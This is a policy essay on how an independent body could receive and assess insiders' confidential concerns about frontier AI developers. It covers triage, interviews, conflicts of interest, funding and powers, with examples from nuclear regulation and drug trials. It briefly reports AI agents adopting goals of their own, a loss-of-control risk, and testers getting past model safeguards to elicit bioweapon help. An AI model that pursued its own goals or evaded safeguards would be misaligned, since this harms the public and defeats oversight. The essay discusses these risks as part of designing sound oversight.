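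The evidence closest to AI is a collection of 22 cases that AIWI last updated in March 2026. Six involve named people, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, and 16 summarise anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI chose them from more than 70 cases, relied on public sources and did not contact the companies. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. These counts may reflect worse conduct, more press attention or staff who are more willing to talk.

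AIWI reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company. This is weak evidence of how often insiders are right, because AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that attracted no scrutiny would probably not have been included in the collection.

The anonymous cases are more useful as examples of the reports the body might receive. Some could be grave, such as the claim that OpenAI cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Others would fall outside the body's remit, such as the claim that Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, had completed no data-centre deals six months after its announcement. That might interest investors, but it describes no serious harm.

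### From a report to a finding

Most concerns won't be grave, but a few will be urgent, so the body has to sort them before it knows which are true. It should ask how bad the harm would be if the report were right, and how soon it would be too late to prevent it. A report that a company plans to release a bioweapon-capable model on Friday needs attention the same day, even if its source is doubtful, while a report that a research programme might produce such a model in two years can wait for a careful review.

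The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does something similar with reports about nuclear plants. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), staff assess how much each allegation matters for safety and respond immediately to an "overriding safety issue". A review board decides how to evaluate each allegation. The NRC says board members generally don't use the sender's name in their meetings.

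Existing deadlines are too slow for AI. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel gives its staff 45 days to recommend what to do with a disclosure, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to resolve allegations within 180 days, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. If a developer tests a model for only a few days before release, the model could be in use long before either deadline passes. The body should probably allow a day or two for urgent cases and several weeks for the rest.

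The reviewers' next step is to question the sender through the intake officer. For the tester, they would want to know:

- What did you see yourself, and what did someone tell you?
- How many attempts did it take to get past the safeguards, and how many failed?
- Did the model give more help than a search engine or a textbook would?
- Did you test the version that the company released?
- Who at the company disagrees with you, and what would they say?

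The last question may be the most useful. Someone who can explain the opposing view fairly has probably considered it, and reviewers can use the answer to decide what to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the NRC also goes back to its sources for more information, which is one reason it prefers to know who they are.

Next, the body should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the sender. It could search its own files, including those about other developers, or ask an outside expert to repeat a test on the public version of the model. The Office of Special Counsel closes duplicate allegations when it screens new ones. Before closing an apparent duplicate, a recipient body should find out whether it comes from a different person with separate knowledge, because such a report could raise the figure from 22% to 71%.

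One of the anonymous cases shows why the type of evidence matters. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said that the company's Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. AIWI also notes that xAI made no reports in 2024 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material, while other AI companies made 67,000. That many workers' accounts are hard to dismiss, although people who worked together may have influenced one another. The reporting figure comes from outside that group. It can't show what Grok produced, but it supports the suspicion that xAI was handling the problem badly.

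The body will usually need to ask the company about a concern eventually, and the company may have an innocent explanation. The policy of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is to request information from the plant's operator whenever possible and appropriate, and always when there is an overriding safety issue. The operator has the records and is the only one who can fix the fault quickly. But the practice has long had critics, including the Project On Government Oversight, which in 2009 urged the NRC to refer "as few allegations as possible" to the companies. The NRC's policy at the time was to refer as many as possible.

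POGO's advice suits AI better, because a question from the body to a company can expose the person who raised the concern. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read the company's Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to identify which employees had access to leaked information. A company could use the same kind of tool on a letter from the body to identify who had access to the information in it.

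It would be safer to send every developer the same long questionnaire each quarter. The body could ask for the dangerous-capability results of every released model, the version tested and the safeguards in place at release, so the answer it needed about the tester's model would be one line among dozens. This only works for questions the body could have thought of without the insider, and for concerns that can wait until the next quarter. Where the questionnaire won't work, the insider would have to decide whether to accept the risk of a direct question.

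The body should then show the insider the company's reply, edited if necessary. The insider might notice, for example, that the company had answered a question about a different version of the model. The Office of Special Counsel sets a good precedent. When it sends a disclosure to the head of a government agency, the agency investigates itself, which is an obvious weakness. But the office's lawyers check whether the resulting report is reasonable, and the whistleblower can comment on it before it goes to the President and Congress.

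The final step is a written finding in which the members should state what they think happened, how confident they are, what they couldn't examine and why anyone disagreed. For example, four of five members might think there is a 70% chance that the company released the model knowing its safeguards were broken, while the fifth puts the chance at 30% because nobody has tested the final version. A single verdict of "credible" would hide that disagreement. Numbers also let the body check its record later, since about seven in ten of its 70% findings should turn out to be right. But with only a few findings a year, it would take a long time to learn much from this check.

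### What could the body settle in advance?

The nearest equivalent to a trial's stopping boundary may be the safety framework that SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow. If a company has written that a model with a certain capability needs certain safeguards before release, the reviewers only have to establish whether the model had the capability and whether the safeguards were in place, without deciding how much bioweapon risk is acceptable.

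The company writes these rules and can rewrite them, and a recipient body would have no power to make them stricter. The body should at least keep a dated copy of every version and judge each concern by the version in force at the time. If a company loosened a threshold just before its model would have crossed it, the change would be worth investigating.

The body could also agree in advance how confident it must be before taking each kind of step. Suppose its members think that ignoring a grave danger would be 20 times as bad as making a needless inquiry. They should then inquire whenever the chance of a grave danger exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. In the example, a single flagged report is enough, because it puts the chance at 22%. For a more drastic step, where a false alarm would do as much damage as a missed danger, the chance would have to exceed 50%, which would take two independent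 reports in the example.

These thresholds are much less rigorous than a trial's, because nobody can calculate their false alarm rate. A member's estimate of 70% is a judgement, and the member could raise it to get past the threshold. Writing the threshold down still helps, because colleagues can then ask what new evidence justified the higher number.

No list of thresholds will cover everything. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, addresses a similar problem in designing a system for reporting harm from AI products. It warns that broad or vague criteria could swamp the system with poor reports, and proposes making reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest. The body could guarantee a full review of concerns that meet a narrow definition, such as a breach of a safety framework, and use its judgement on the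 others. It should still accept those others, because the most dangerous development may be one that the definitions don't cover.

### Pessimists and people with grudges

The body would probably hear mainly from employees who already think AI will end in disaster. Ten pessimists on one team may read the same ambiguous test result in the same way, so their reports are much less independent than reports from ten separate witnesses.

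The body can best tell a grave concern from a mistaken one by separating what people saw from what they predict. For example, Jacob Coxon claims that staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully. Reviewers could test this by sampling recent code changes and counting how many a person had read. They can't test his prediction that humanity will probably lose control of AI, so it should carry almost no weight in a finding. A report from someone who is generally optimistic about the company deserves extra attention, since that person was less likely to see danger in an ordinary event. Bias can also lead people to overlook danger, because employees who hold valuable shares have a reason to believe that everything is fine.

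Other reports will come from people with a grievance. Stubben and Welch mention that employees who expect to lose their jobs may make frivolous complaints to gain legal protection. An employee could lend even a false complaint the body's authority by telling a journalist that independent experts were looking into it.

More complaints of this kind would also make true ones less effective. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misconduct, but reports without merit reduced prosecutors' incentive to investigate, which undid some of the benefit. In the earlier example, if an easier channel brought in 100 extra concerns, none of them grave, the chance that a flagged concern was grave would fall from 22% to 12%.

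The body should still hear people with grudges, because someone whom a company has treated badly may also have seen a real danger, and may have been mistreated for objecting to it. The reviewers should judge the claim on its evidence and refer the employment dispute to a lawyer. The Office of Special Counsel similarly separates complaints of retaliation from disclosures of wrongdoing, though one lawyer handles both when they come from the same person. To protect its authority, the body could refuse to confirm whether it had received any particular concern and state publicly that only its written findings represent its view.

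These replies address grievances fairly well, because reviewers can check the facts. They address pessimism less well, because careful questioning can't recover evidence from colleagues who saw nothing wrong and never wrote in.

### Interviewing people who did not come forward

The body could ask those colleagues directly. It might regularly interview staff at each developer in confidence, whether or not anyone had raised a concern, and ask everyone the same questions. If two people say that a monitoring system is failing and 25 others who use it say it works, the reviewers know far more than they would have learned from the two alone.

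The NRC already uses evidence other than voluntary reports. To judge whether workers at a plant feel free to raise safety concerns, it considers trends in allegations, its inspectors' observations, and reviews of the company's own concerns programme. NRC managers also tell the inspectors based at a plant about open allegations there, so that the inspectors can keep them in mind on their ordinary rounds.

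Suppose 200 people at a developer work on its most advanced model, and six of them know about a failed safety test. If the body interviews 30 of the 200 at random, it has a 63% chance of interviewing at least one of the six. If each of the six has only a 50% chance of mentioning the test when interviewed, the body has a 38% chance of hearing about it. If only one person knows, the body has just a 15% chance of hearing about it, even if that person would answer honestly. Interviews on this scale would find widely known problems much more reliably than problems few people know about.

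Sampling could also expose a source, if only one of the 30 had attended a meeting that the body later asked about. Interviewing all 200 would avoid this, and would also help conceal an insider who had already contacted the body, since everyone on the team would have spoken with it privately. At half an hour each, the interviews would take 100 hours, which seems feasible once or twice a year.

The developer would have to agree to the interviews, and it would be tempted to control them, as OpenAI does by choosing which employees may talk freely to Apollo. Interviews would correct for self-selection only if the body had a complete list of the relevant staff, including contractors, and no company lawyer was in the room. Even then, people who distrust the promise of confidentiality will give bland answers. Specific questions may help, because it is harder to be vague when asked "When did you last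 see a model fail a safety test, and what happened next?" than when asked "Do you have any concerns?"

The case for these interviews rests on arithmetic and another industry's practice, so a small pilot at one willing developer would be a sensible start. The company might welcome the pilot because routine interviews could clear it of a false accusation, whereas insiders will almost never contact the body on their own to report that a safety test went well.

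## Who should sit on the body, and how can it stay independent?

The people who question insiders and write the findings need to understand frontier models and have no reason to favour or punish the companies that build them. People who meet both conditions will be hard to find.

Data monitoring committees deal with this partly by staying small. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA says a committee may have as few as three members but should cover all the skills the trial needs. Most committees consist of doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician who knows how to monitor trials. Committees for unusually risky trials may also include an ethicist.

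The chair needs more committee experience than the other members, because they will look to the chair for guidance on both science and procedure. The FDA expects clinical trial sponsors to want a chair who can reconcile different opinions and will stay for the whole trial. Nobody has chaired a body that receives AI risk concerns, so the best candidate might be someone who has led a clinical trial committee or an accident investigation, even if they know little about machine learning.

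### Seven seats

A recipient body could start with seven members:

- two machine learning researchers with recent experience of large models, who can judge whether a test result means what the insider thinks it means;
- a security specialist, for concerns about cyberattacks and stolen models, who could also check how the body protects its own files;
- a risk assessor from an industry such as nuclear power, who is used to estimating the chance of rare disasters;
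- an employment lawyer, who knows what the body can ask of insiders without costing them their legal protection;
- an investigator, such as a former accident inspector, who can test a story against documents;
- a public-interest member.

This list has no biologist, although the main question in the bioweapon tester's case is about biology. A small body can't cover every danger, so it should keep a list of specialists to call on, already checked for conflicts of interest.

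The public-interest seat may be the hardest to fill. The FDA's 2006 guidance suggests that a trial committee might include someone with the disease, or a close relative of someone with it, provided they aren't in the trial. Hayes (2024) reports in *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* that the 2024 draft left patients out and that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked the agency to put them back. With AI, almost everyone is at risk, so no single group has an obvious claim to the seat. Someone who has run a public health department might suit it, having dealt with the consequences of other people's mistakes.

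A board of seven members would be small for an AI board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines five choices a company faces when it sets one up: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. The boards it lists range from 8 members, at Google, to 22, at Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Larger boards can handle more cases, but their members find it harder to agree. On a small board, one member's conflict of interest matters more. Each extra member of a body that receives confidential concerns is also another person who could leak them.

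Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could act as a contact point for whistleblowers. They call this role very promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". They add that a board outside the company could build up expertise by working for several companies, though they expect few companies to accept one.

### Quorum, urgent meetings and terms

Suppose each of the seven members has an 80% chance of being free at a day's notice. If the rules require five members, an urgent meeting can go ahead about 85% of the time. But if two members must stay out of the case because of conflicts of interest, all five of the others have to be free, and the chance falls to 33%. With the same two members out, a rule requiring only three would raise the chance to 94%.

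It makes sense to let three members, including a machine learning researcher, handle urgent cases and to have the full body review what they did within a week or so. In its draft, the FDA similarly wants a committee's charter to define a quorum by discipline as well as by number. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a quorum can bias a board towards doing nothing, and that a board which meets only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings and two days' notice of remote ones, with an exception for imminent emergencies. A recipient body would need that exception more often, since a model might be due for release within days.

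Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can renew twice. Renewal gives members a reason to please whoever decides on it, so a single term of about four years seems better. A much longer term would be risky because someone who left a frontier AI developer six years ago may know little about its current systems. Terms should also end at different times, because if the body replaced everyone at once, no member would remember why it had set a file aside. The terms of all 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI end on the same day, 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's Washington information centre.

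### The VIGOR trial

Conflicts of interest on the data monitoring committee, or safety board, of the VIGOR drug trial became a scandal in 2006. The trial, run by the drug company Merck, compared the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older one, naproxen. In 1999 Merck appointed Michael Weinblatt, a Boston rheumatologist, to chair the five-member committee. The American broadcaster NPR later investigated the committee, partly using Merck documents. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a post on the medical blog Health Care Renewal, quotes much of NPR's report.

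As the trial went on, the committee saw a widening gap in harmful events between patients on Vioxx and patients on naproxen. At its last meeting, in December 1999, it decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but it asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, the company proposed to count only the heart problems reported at least one month before the study ended, and he agreed. As a result, three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients were missing from Merck's article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, as evidence grew that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

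When Weinblatt became chair, he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck shares. Soon after he accepted the cut-off date, while some patients in the trial were still taking their pills, he signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for 12 days over two years, at $5,000 a day. Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not advised or spoken for Merck while on the committee. Merck's documents showed otherwise, and he then found that he had given talks for the company in the summer of 1999, which he said he had forgotten. A Merck employee also attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.

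The replies that Health Care Renewal quotes dispute only what these facts mean. Weinblatt said he had always used his independent medical judgement, and that the committee had finished its work before he joined the advisory board. Merck's lawyer said the employee had not stifled discussion. Curt Furberg, a professor at Wake Forest University, said the contract could be seen as "payback" for loyalty. That is an inference, and NPR found no proof that money changed anyone's decision.

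It is also unclear whether the decision was wrong given what the committee knew. Furberg and two other experts thought in retrospect that it should have stopped the trial. The committee said it couldn't tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems or naproxen was preventing them. Furberg replied that there was no good evidence that naproxen prevented them. The committee may have been sincerely uncertain, but a patient choosing between the two painkillers has little reason to care why one comes with more heart attacks. A committee with no ties to Merck might have made the same choice, but this one's ties make it hard to be confident that it chose for the right reasons.

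The FDA's current draft would have prevented some of this. It says committee members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor, apart from their pay for serving, and it keeps company staff out of closed sessions. It is less clear about a job that starts after the last formal meeting. If Bjorkman had really forgotten his talks, declarations of interest would not have caught them. A recipient body should therefore ask every developer to list its payments to members, and compare that list with the members' declarations.

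### A shortage of people without conflicts

A $73,000 holding is small by the standards of the AI industry. Based on the pay figures Ganz and Koch cite, a typical Anthropic engineer receives about $245,000 to $317,000 of equity each year. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model hold shares like these, used to work for a developer, or hope to work for one.

Share ownership is the easiest of these conflicts to write a rule for. The FDA's draft also bars financial ties to the sponsor's direct competitors, and this body needs the same rule. Someone who owns OpenAI shares could profit by playing down a concern about OpenAI or by exaggerating one about Anthropic. Since the body would hear concerns about every developer, that person would have a conflict in nearly every case, so recusal (standing aside from a case) wouldn't help. Members should own no shares or options in any frontier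 developer. A blind trust would help little until the trustee had sold the shares, because the owner would know what was in it. Ordinary index funds seem acceptable, since almost anyone with a pension owns some technology stock.

If the body refused everyone who had ever worked for an AI developer, it would lose most of the people who know how these companies operate. It could instead keep former employees out of cases about their old company for, say, three years.

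Medicine has had to make the same compromise between independence and expertise. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) says that senior researchers will often have some earlier connection with the sponsor or investigators. In a National Law Review summary of the FDA draft, a law firm warns that too narrow a definition of independence could exclude knowledgeable people. Hayes reports that the drug industry's main American trade group asked the FDA for flexibility because so few people are qualified. The industry has an interest in looser rules, but in 2013 DeMets had already described "a serious shortage" of trained members.

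The shortage in AI may be less severe than it sounds. The UN received more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places on its AI panel, according to Euronews (2026). Many people are therefore willing to serve on such a body, although the panel covers much more than frontier models and most of the candidates may know little about them. A recipient body would need only two people with frontier experience at a time, or about five in a decade if terms last four years.

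Many university researchers, though obvious candidates, aren't independent either. Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that industry pays for much AI research. An academic whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants or free computing has an ongoing financial tie to that developer, just as an employee does. The body could pay a university to replace that support during a member's term, which would be cheaper than matching a developer's salaries.

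### How members come to serve the companies

A drug company usually appoints the committee that monitors its trial. This is probably the worst feature of the medical model to copy, because a developer could pick people who would never challenge it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate formation committee choose an ethics board's first members, and that the board itself choose later ones. That keeps the company out of the selection, but members who choose their own successors may keep choosing their friends. It would be safer to let different institutions fill different seats, such as an engineering academy, a lawyers' association and a public health body. Developers could point out a candidate's conflicts of interest but could not veto anyone.

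Appointments can also fail because people distrust the members. Google announced an outside AI council in 2019 and closed it a week later, after protests about two of the members. Whoever chooses a recipient body's first members would do well to ask AI staff in confidence whom they would trust, since the staff's trust matters most.

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are directors of the organisation whose decisions they review. When OpenAI created the committee in 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who left it a few months later. An insider who distrusts the leadership has little reason to see the committee as separate from the rest of the company.

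Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust limits financial conflicts of interest by having trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can also elect a majority of the company's board, which is more power than a body receiving AI risk concerns is likely to get. But Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trust exists to govern one company rather than to hear complaints from several.

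*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and found independent oversight largely absent. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies may do more in practice than their policies state, but the body can't count on every developer having an independent counterpart for it to work with.

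Relying on a company for *access* undermines independence more slowly. An overseer, such as an embedded assessor, may soften a report to keep information coming. A recipient body would face less of this pressure because much of its evidence would come from insiders. It would still need the company's cooperation for questionnaires and interviews, so it should ask every developer for the same access and publish a list of refusals. Schuett and colleagues also warn that reports from management may be too positive and reports from whistleblowers too negative. The body should therefore not rely on either alone.

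A company can also leave its overseers out of a decision. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an 11-member ethics board for its police technology. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine members resigned. They had plainly kept their independence, and it probably helped that they had little to lose. Axon paid them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each official meeting, of which there were only two a year. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries, which would be harder to give up.

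But Axon's members lost their influence when they resigned, and the company set up a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. A body that belonged to no single developer would be harder to replace, but a developer that had joined by contract could still leave.

*Future jobs* are harder to regulate than current ones. OpenAI has cooling-off rules for its embedded assessors, and a recipient body could bar its members from taking work, grants or shares from any frontier developer for two years after they leave. With a four-year term, that means six years away from the industry. An engineer who could have earned $557,000 a year would give up about $3.3 million, minus whatever the body paid. Few would accept that, so the body should pay members during those two years and expect to recruit mainly from universities, government laboratories and people near retirement.

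*Friendship* matters because the field is small and people move between developers. Jacob Coxon, for instance, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The FDA advises sponsors not to appoint people whose relationships with investigators or company staff could affect their objectivity. A recipient body should ask its members about partners, close friends and former students at each developer, and recuse members from cases that involve those people.

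Recusal can reveal which company has been reported, a problem that trial committees don't have. If a member announces that she is standing aside because her husband works at Google, everyone present learns that someone has reported Google. If she knows that the concern involves only one team, she may even guess who reported it. The intake officer should therefore check each new file against a register of members' interests and send it only to members without a conflict, so that the others don't know it exists. To stop the officer from choosing sympathetic reviewers, a second officer should check every exclusion.

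Shared ideology may be the hardest form of capture to notice, because the people involved sincerely agree. A member who believes that a safety-minded company must stay ahead of its rivals may excuse that company's lapses, while one who believes that all frontier development is reckless may see every lapse as proof. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by a research group called the AI Accountability Lab, identifies 249 examples of how the industry gains influence in 100 news articles. One of the most common kinds was influence over how people talk and think about AI. News articles can't show how common capture is, but they suggest that looking only for payments would miss a lot of it.

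The FDA treats strong opinions about a drug as an "intellectual" conflict and says that people who hold them are usually unsuitable. Some companies objected, including the drug maker Samsung Bioepis, which told the agency that experts on rare diseases are scarce and that disclosing conflicts could partly address them. In AI, a strict ban on people with strong opinions would exclude nearly everyone who has thought hard about catastrophic risk. The body should instead choose members who disagree with one another, publish what each has said about AI risk, and have each member judge a case in writing before hearing the others' views.

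### Who should pay?

Meta's Oversight Board has a budget of $20 million a year. Meta pays the money into a trust several years in advance, so it can't easily punish a ruling by stopping the next payment. A recipient body could use the same arrangement with several companies contributing. It could survive one developer leaving if six shared the cost equally, but might not if that developer had paid half. The companies could still refuse to renew the funding, and the body's members would know this as the final year approached.

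A levy would remove that threat, because the law would require every frontier developer to pay whether or not it supported the body. The levy should be a fixed sum, set for perhaps five years. If it were a share of revenue, the body would reduce its own income by persuading developers to withdraw profitable models. The main drawback is that a levy needs legislation, and the companies would lobby over the amount.

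*Government* funding avoids dependence on the companies but creates dependence on politicians. Schuett and colleagues thought government funding implausible for an ethics board at a single company, but it makes more sense for a body that covers a whole industry. A government may also be a developer's customer, as in Google's deal with the Pentagon, and may not want to hear that the product is unsafe. Public bodies can also grow close to the companies they regulate. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, the Senate Finance Committee held a hearing, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), at which an FDA drug-safety official testified and the agency was criticized as too cozy with drug companies.

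Governments can misuse oversight in the other direction too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and the suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that officials imposed and then reversed the suspension at their own discretion, without any statutory process. An administration that wanted to act against a particular company would benefit from a critical report by an independent body, and might try to influence who wrote it.

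Donors can act faster than legislators and don't need a company's consent. But wealthy people who care about AI often also invest in it, which caused problems for the UN's panel.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI for governments. The panel doesn't receive confidential concerns, but independence is the main thing it offers, as it would be for a body that does.

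Governments argued about that independence from the start. According to Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, the bloc wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep big technology companies out, but four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's earlier *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, with up to three industry-linked specialists in each working group. That division would suit a recipient body, which could consult company experts on general technical questions without giving them a vote or access to its files.

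Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The resolution that created the panel left it to write its own working rules.

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel's first report for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how the panel would manage their influence. The report did not state the amounts or conditions of the funding, or include declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said this was "not evidence of capture", which seems right. They wanted the panel to publish every member's interests, set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal, and take money from a common pool so that no donor's contribution paid for a particular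 piece of work.

On 21 September the UN's AI panel published a brief on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. As the headline indicates, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the partisan site BizPac Review in *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026).

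The brief doesn't read like the work of a captured panel. The UN press release that accompanied it, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own. The second finding is bad news for the whole industry, including Anthropic. But an investor in a rival might want a critical report about OpenAI, so harshness alone doesn't prove independence. Readers have to judge the brief by its evidence, which they can do because it is public. They couldn't judge a recipient body's findings this way, so a similar story about its donors would do much more damage.

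Declining all such money would be hard. Tech Policy Press published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, and disclosed beneath the article that it had also received Omidyar grants.

Of the four sources, a fixed levy seems best in the long run. Until a law creates one, the body could take money from several developers and donors, paid in advance into a trust, with no funder providing more than a quarter. It should publish every amount and condition, and refuse money from donors with a large stake in a frontier developer. It should also keep enough in reserve to operate for two years if several funders left together. The body should publish its members' interests too. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. The European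 practice suits this body better because most of its other work will be secret.

### Protecting the members

Members need protection from lawsuits, because a developer could sue them over its trade secrets or its reputation. Paying their own lawyers could ruin members even if they won. DeMets warned in 2013 that clinical trial committees face liability "often with no indemnification", meaning nobody has promised to cover their legal costs and damages.

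The recipient body should give every member that promise in writing and buy insurance to support it, since the body might otherwise run out of money and be unable to keep it. The cover has to continue after a member leaves, because a developer might wait until then to sue. Developers that join by contract could also agree not to sue members for work done in good faith. These protections should not apply to a member who deliberately leaks a secret or trades on one.

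A fixed term also protects members, provided nobody can end it early because they dislike a finding. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a member be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for a substantive decision the member has made. For a recipient body, the reasons might be a leak, a hidden conflict of interest or repeated absence. Someone from outside, perhaps a retired judge, would examine the evidence, and two-thirds of the other members would then have to agree to the removal. A developer's accusation of leaking should not be enough to suspend a member, or developers could easily remove their sharpest critic from a case.

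The FDA's draft calls for similar rules in a committee's charter, including how to disband the committee and how to explain such changes to the agency. A recipient body has no such agency to report to, so it should publish the reasons whenever a member leaves early, as far as secrecy allows.

These protections would make bad members hard to remove as well as good ones, so someone needs to check the body's own work. Schuett and colleagues suggest a central organisation to oversee AI ethics boards. METR, then called ARC Evals, tried something simpler by appointing an outside committee that could publicly criticise its decisions but had no legal power over it. A recipient body could invite two or three outsiders to read a sample of its edited files each year, including some it had rejected. These reviewers would have to follow the same rules on shares and secrecy as the members, and the body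 should not be able to edit what they publish, except to protect a source or remove a dangerous detail.

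## What should the body be able to do once it is convinced?

If the members agree that a developer is doing something dangerous and explain why in a written finding, the developer can ignore the finding unless something obliges it to respond. The recipient body could be limited to giving advice, or it could have the power to demand a written answer by a deadline or to give orders.

### Advice, answers and orders

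Of the powers the body could have, giving advice requires the least legislation. Once insiders can lawfully talk to the body, it can write to a company and advise it to stop. A clinical trial's data monitoring committee also has only the power to advise, but regulators, ethics boards and the threat of lawsuits pressure sponsors to follow its advice. AI developers face much less of that pressure.

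Developers would accept a body that advises them more readily than one that judges them, though even an advisory body would make them nervous. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report safety information to governments, independent experts and one another. They expect developers to worry about losing trade secrets, damaging their reputation, inviting lawsuits and joining a scheme that their competitors stay out of. To support a collective promise to take part, they suggest that each developer pay a deposit and get it back gradually while participating in good faith.

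A deposit could also enforce a *duty to answer*. A developer that joined the body by contract would promise to reply to every finding within a set number of days, and would lose part of its deposit if it didn't. A statute could impose the same duty on developers that refused to join, with a fine for missing the deadline. The developer could still reject the body's advice, but somebody senior would have to investigate and sign the reply.

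The company's lawyers would dislike that signature, because anyone who later sued could use it against the company. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which protect companies from liability arising from their participation. For a recipient body, the protection should cover the company's reply but not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a developer could escape responsibility for a danger by admitting to it.

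*Binding orders* need a statute that sets out which dangers justify an order, how a company can appeal and what happens if it disobeys. A private body probably couldn't hold this power alone in the United States, where courts have generally allowed private organisations to regulate others only under a government agency's supervision. A developer could promise by contract to obey, but if it broke the promise, the body would have to go to court while training continued.

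In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a board with binding authority over a US government-run project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Congress would give the board power to approve or refuse key decisions, such as whether to train a new model. This authority is easier to arrange inside a single project, where technical teams must report to the board and no domestic competitor can overtake the project. A body that receives confidential concerns would deal with several companies racing one another, and would see only what insiders brought it.

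The power to give orders would also change how companies treat the body. A company might let an engineer answer an adviser's question, but it would have a lawyer respond if the answer could shut down a project. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and the risk of a forced halt would presumably deter more. Some insiders might also hesitate to report a fault they want fixed, because they don't want to stop their colleagues' work for months.

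A duty to answer therefore looks like the best power for the body itself, with any power to give orders left to a regulator.

### The AstraZeneca dispute

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had reduced the rate of symptomatic Covid-19 by 79% compared with a placebo, in a trial of about 32,000 people in the United States, Chile and Peru. The trial's monitoring board, 11 experts appointed by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had seen newer and less impressive figures. That night it wrote to the company and to health officials that the published data were "outdated and potentially misleading".

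The board and the company had argued about the data for weeks, according to The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), which describes a copy of the letter that the Washington Post obtained. The 79% figure counted illnesses up to 17 February, and the board had called it "unstable" because reviewers had not yet decided whether many possible cases were Covid-19. With data up to 16 March, the figure was 75%, and the board warned that it could fall to 69%, depending on 33 undecided cases.

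The company's version is different. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the board had approved the interim analysis the Friday before and advised AstraZeneca to keep the undecided cases in mind. The company's team looked at them, judged that they would hardly matter and didn't mention in the announcement that the figure might change. The letter stunned the company's executives, who said nobody had raised the concern with them first. Both accounts could be true, since the board had warned about the undecided cases but could not object to the announcement before seeing it.

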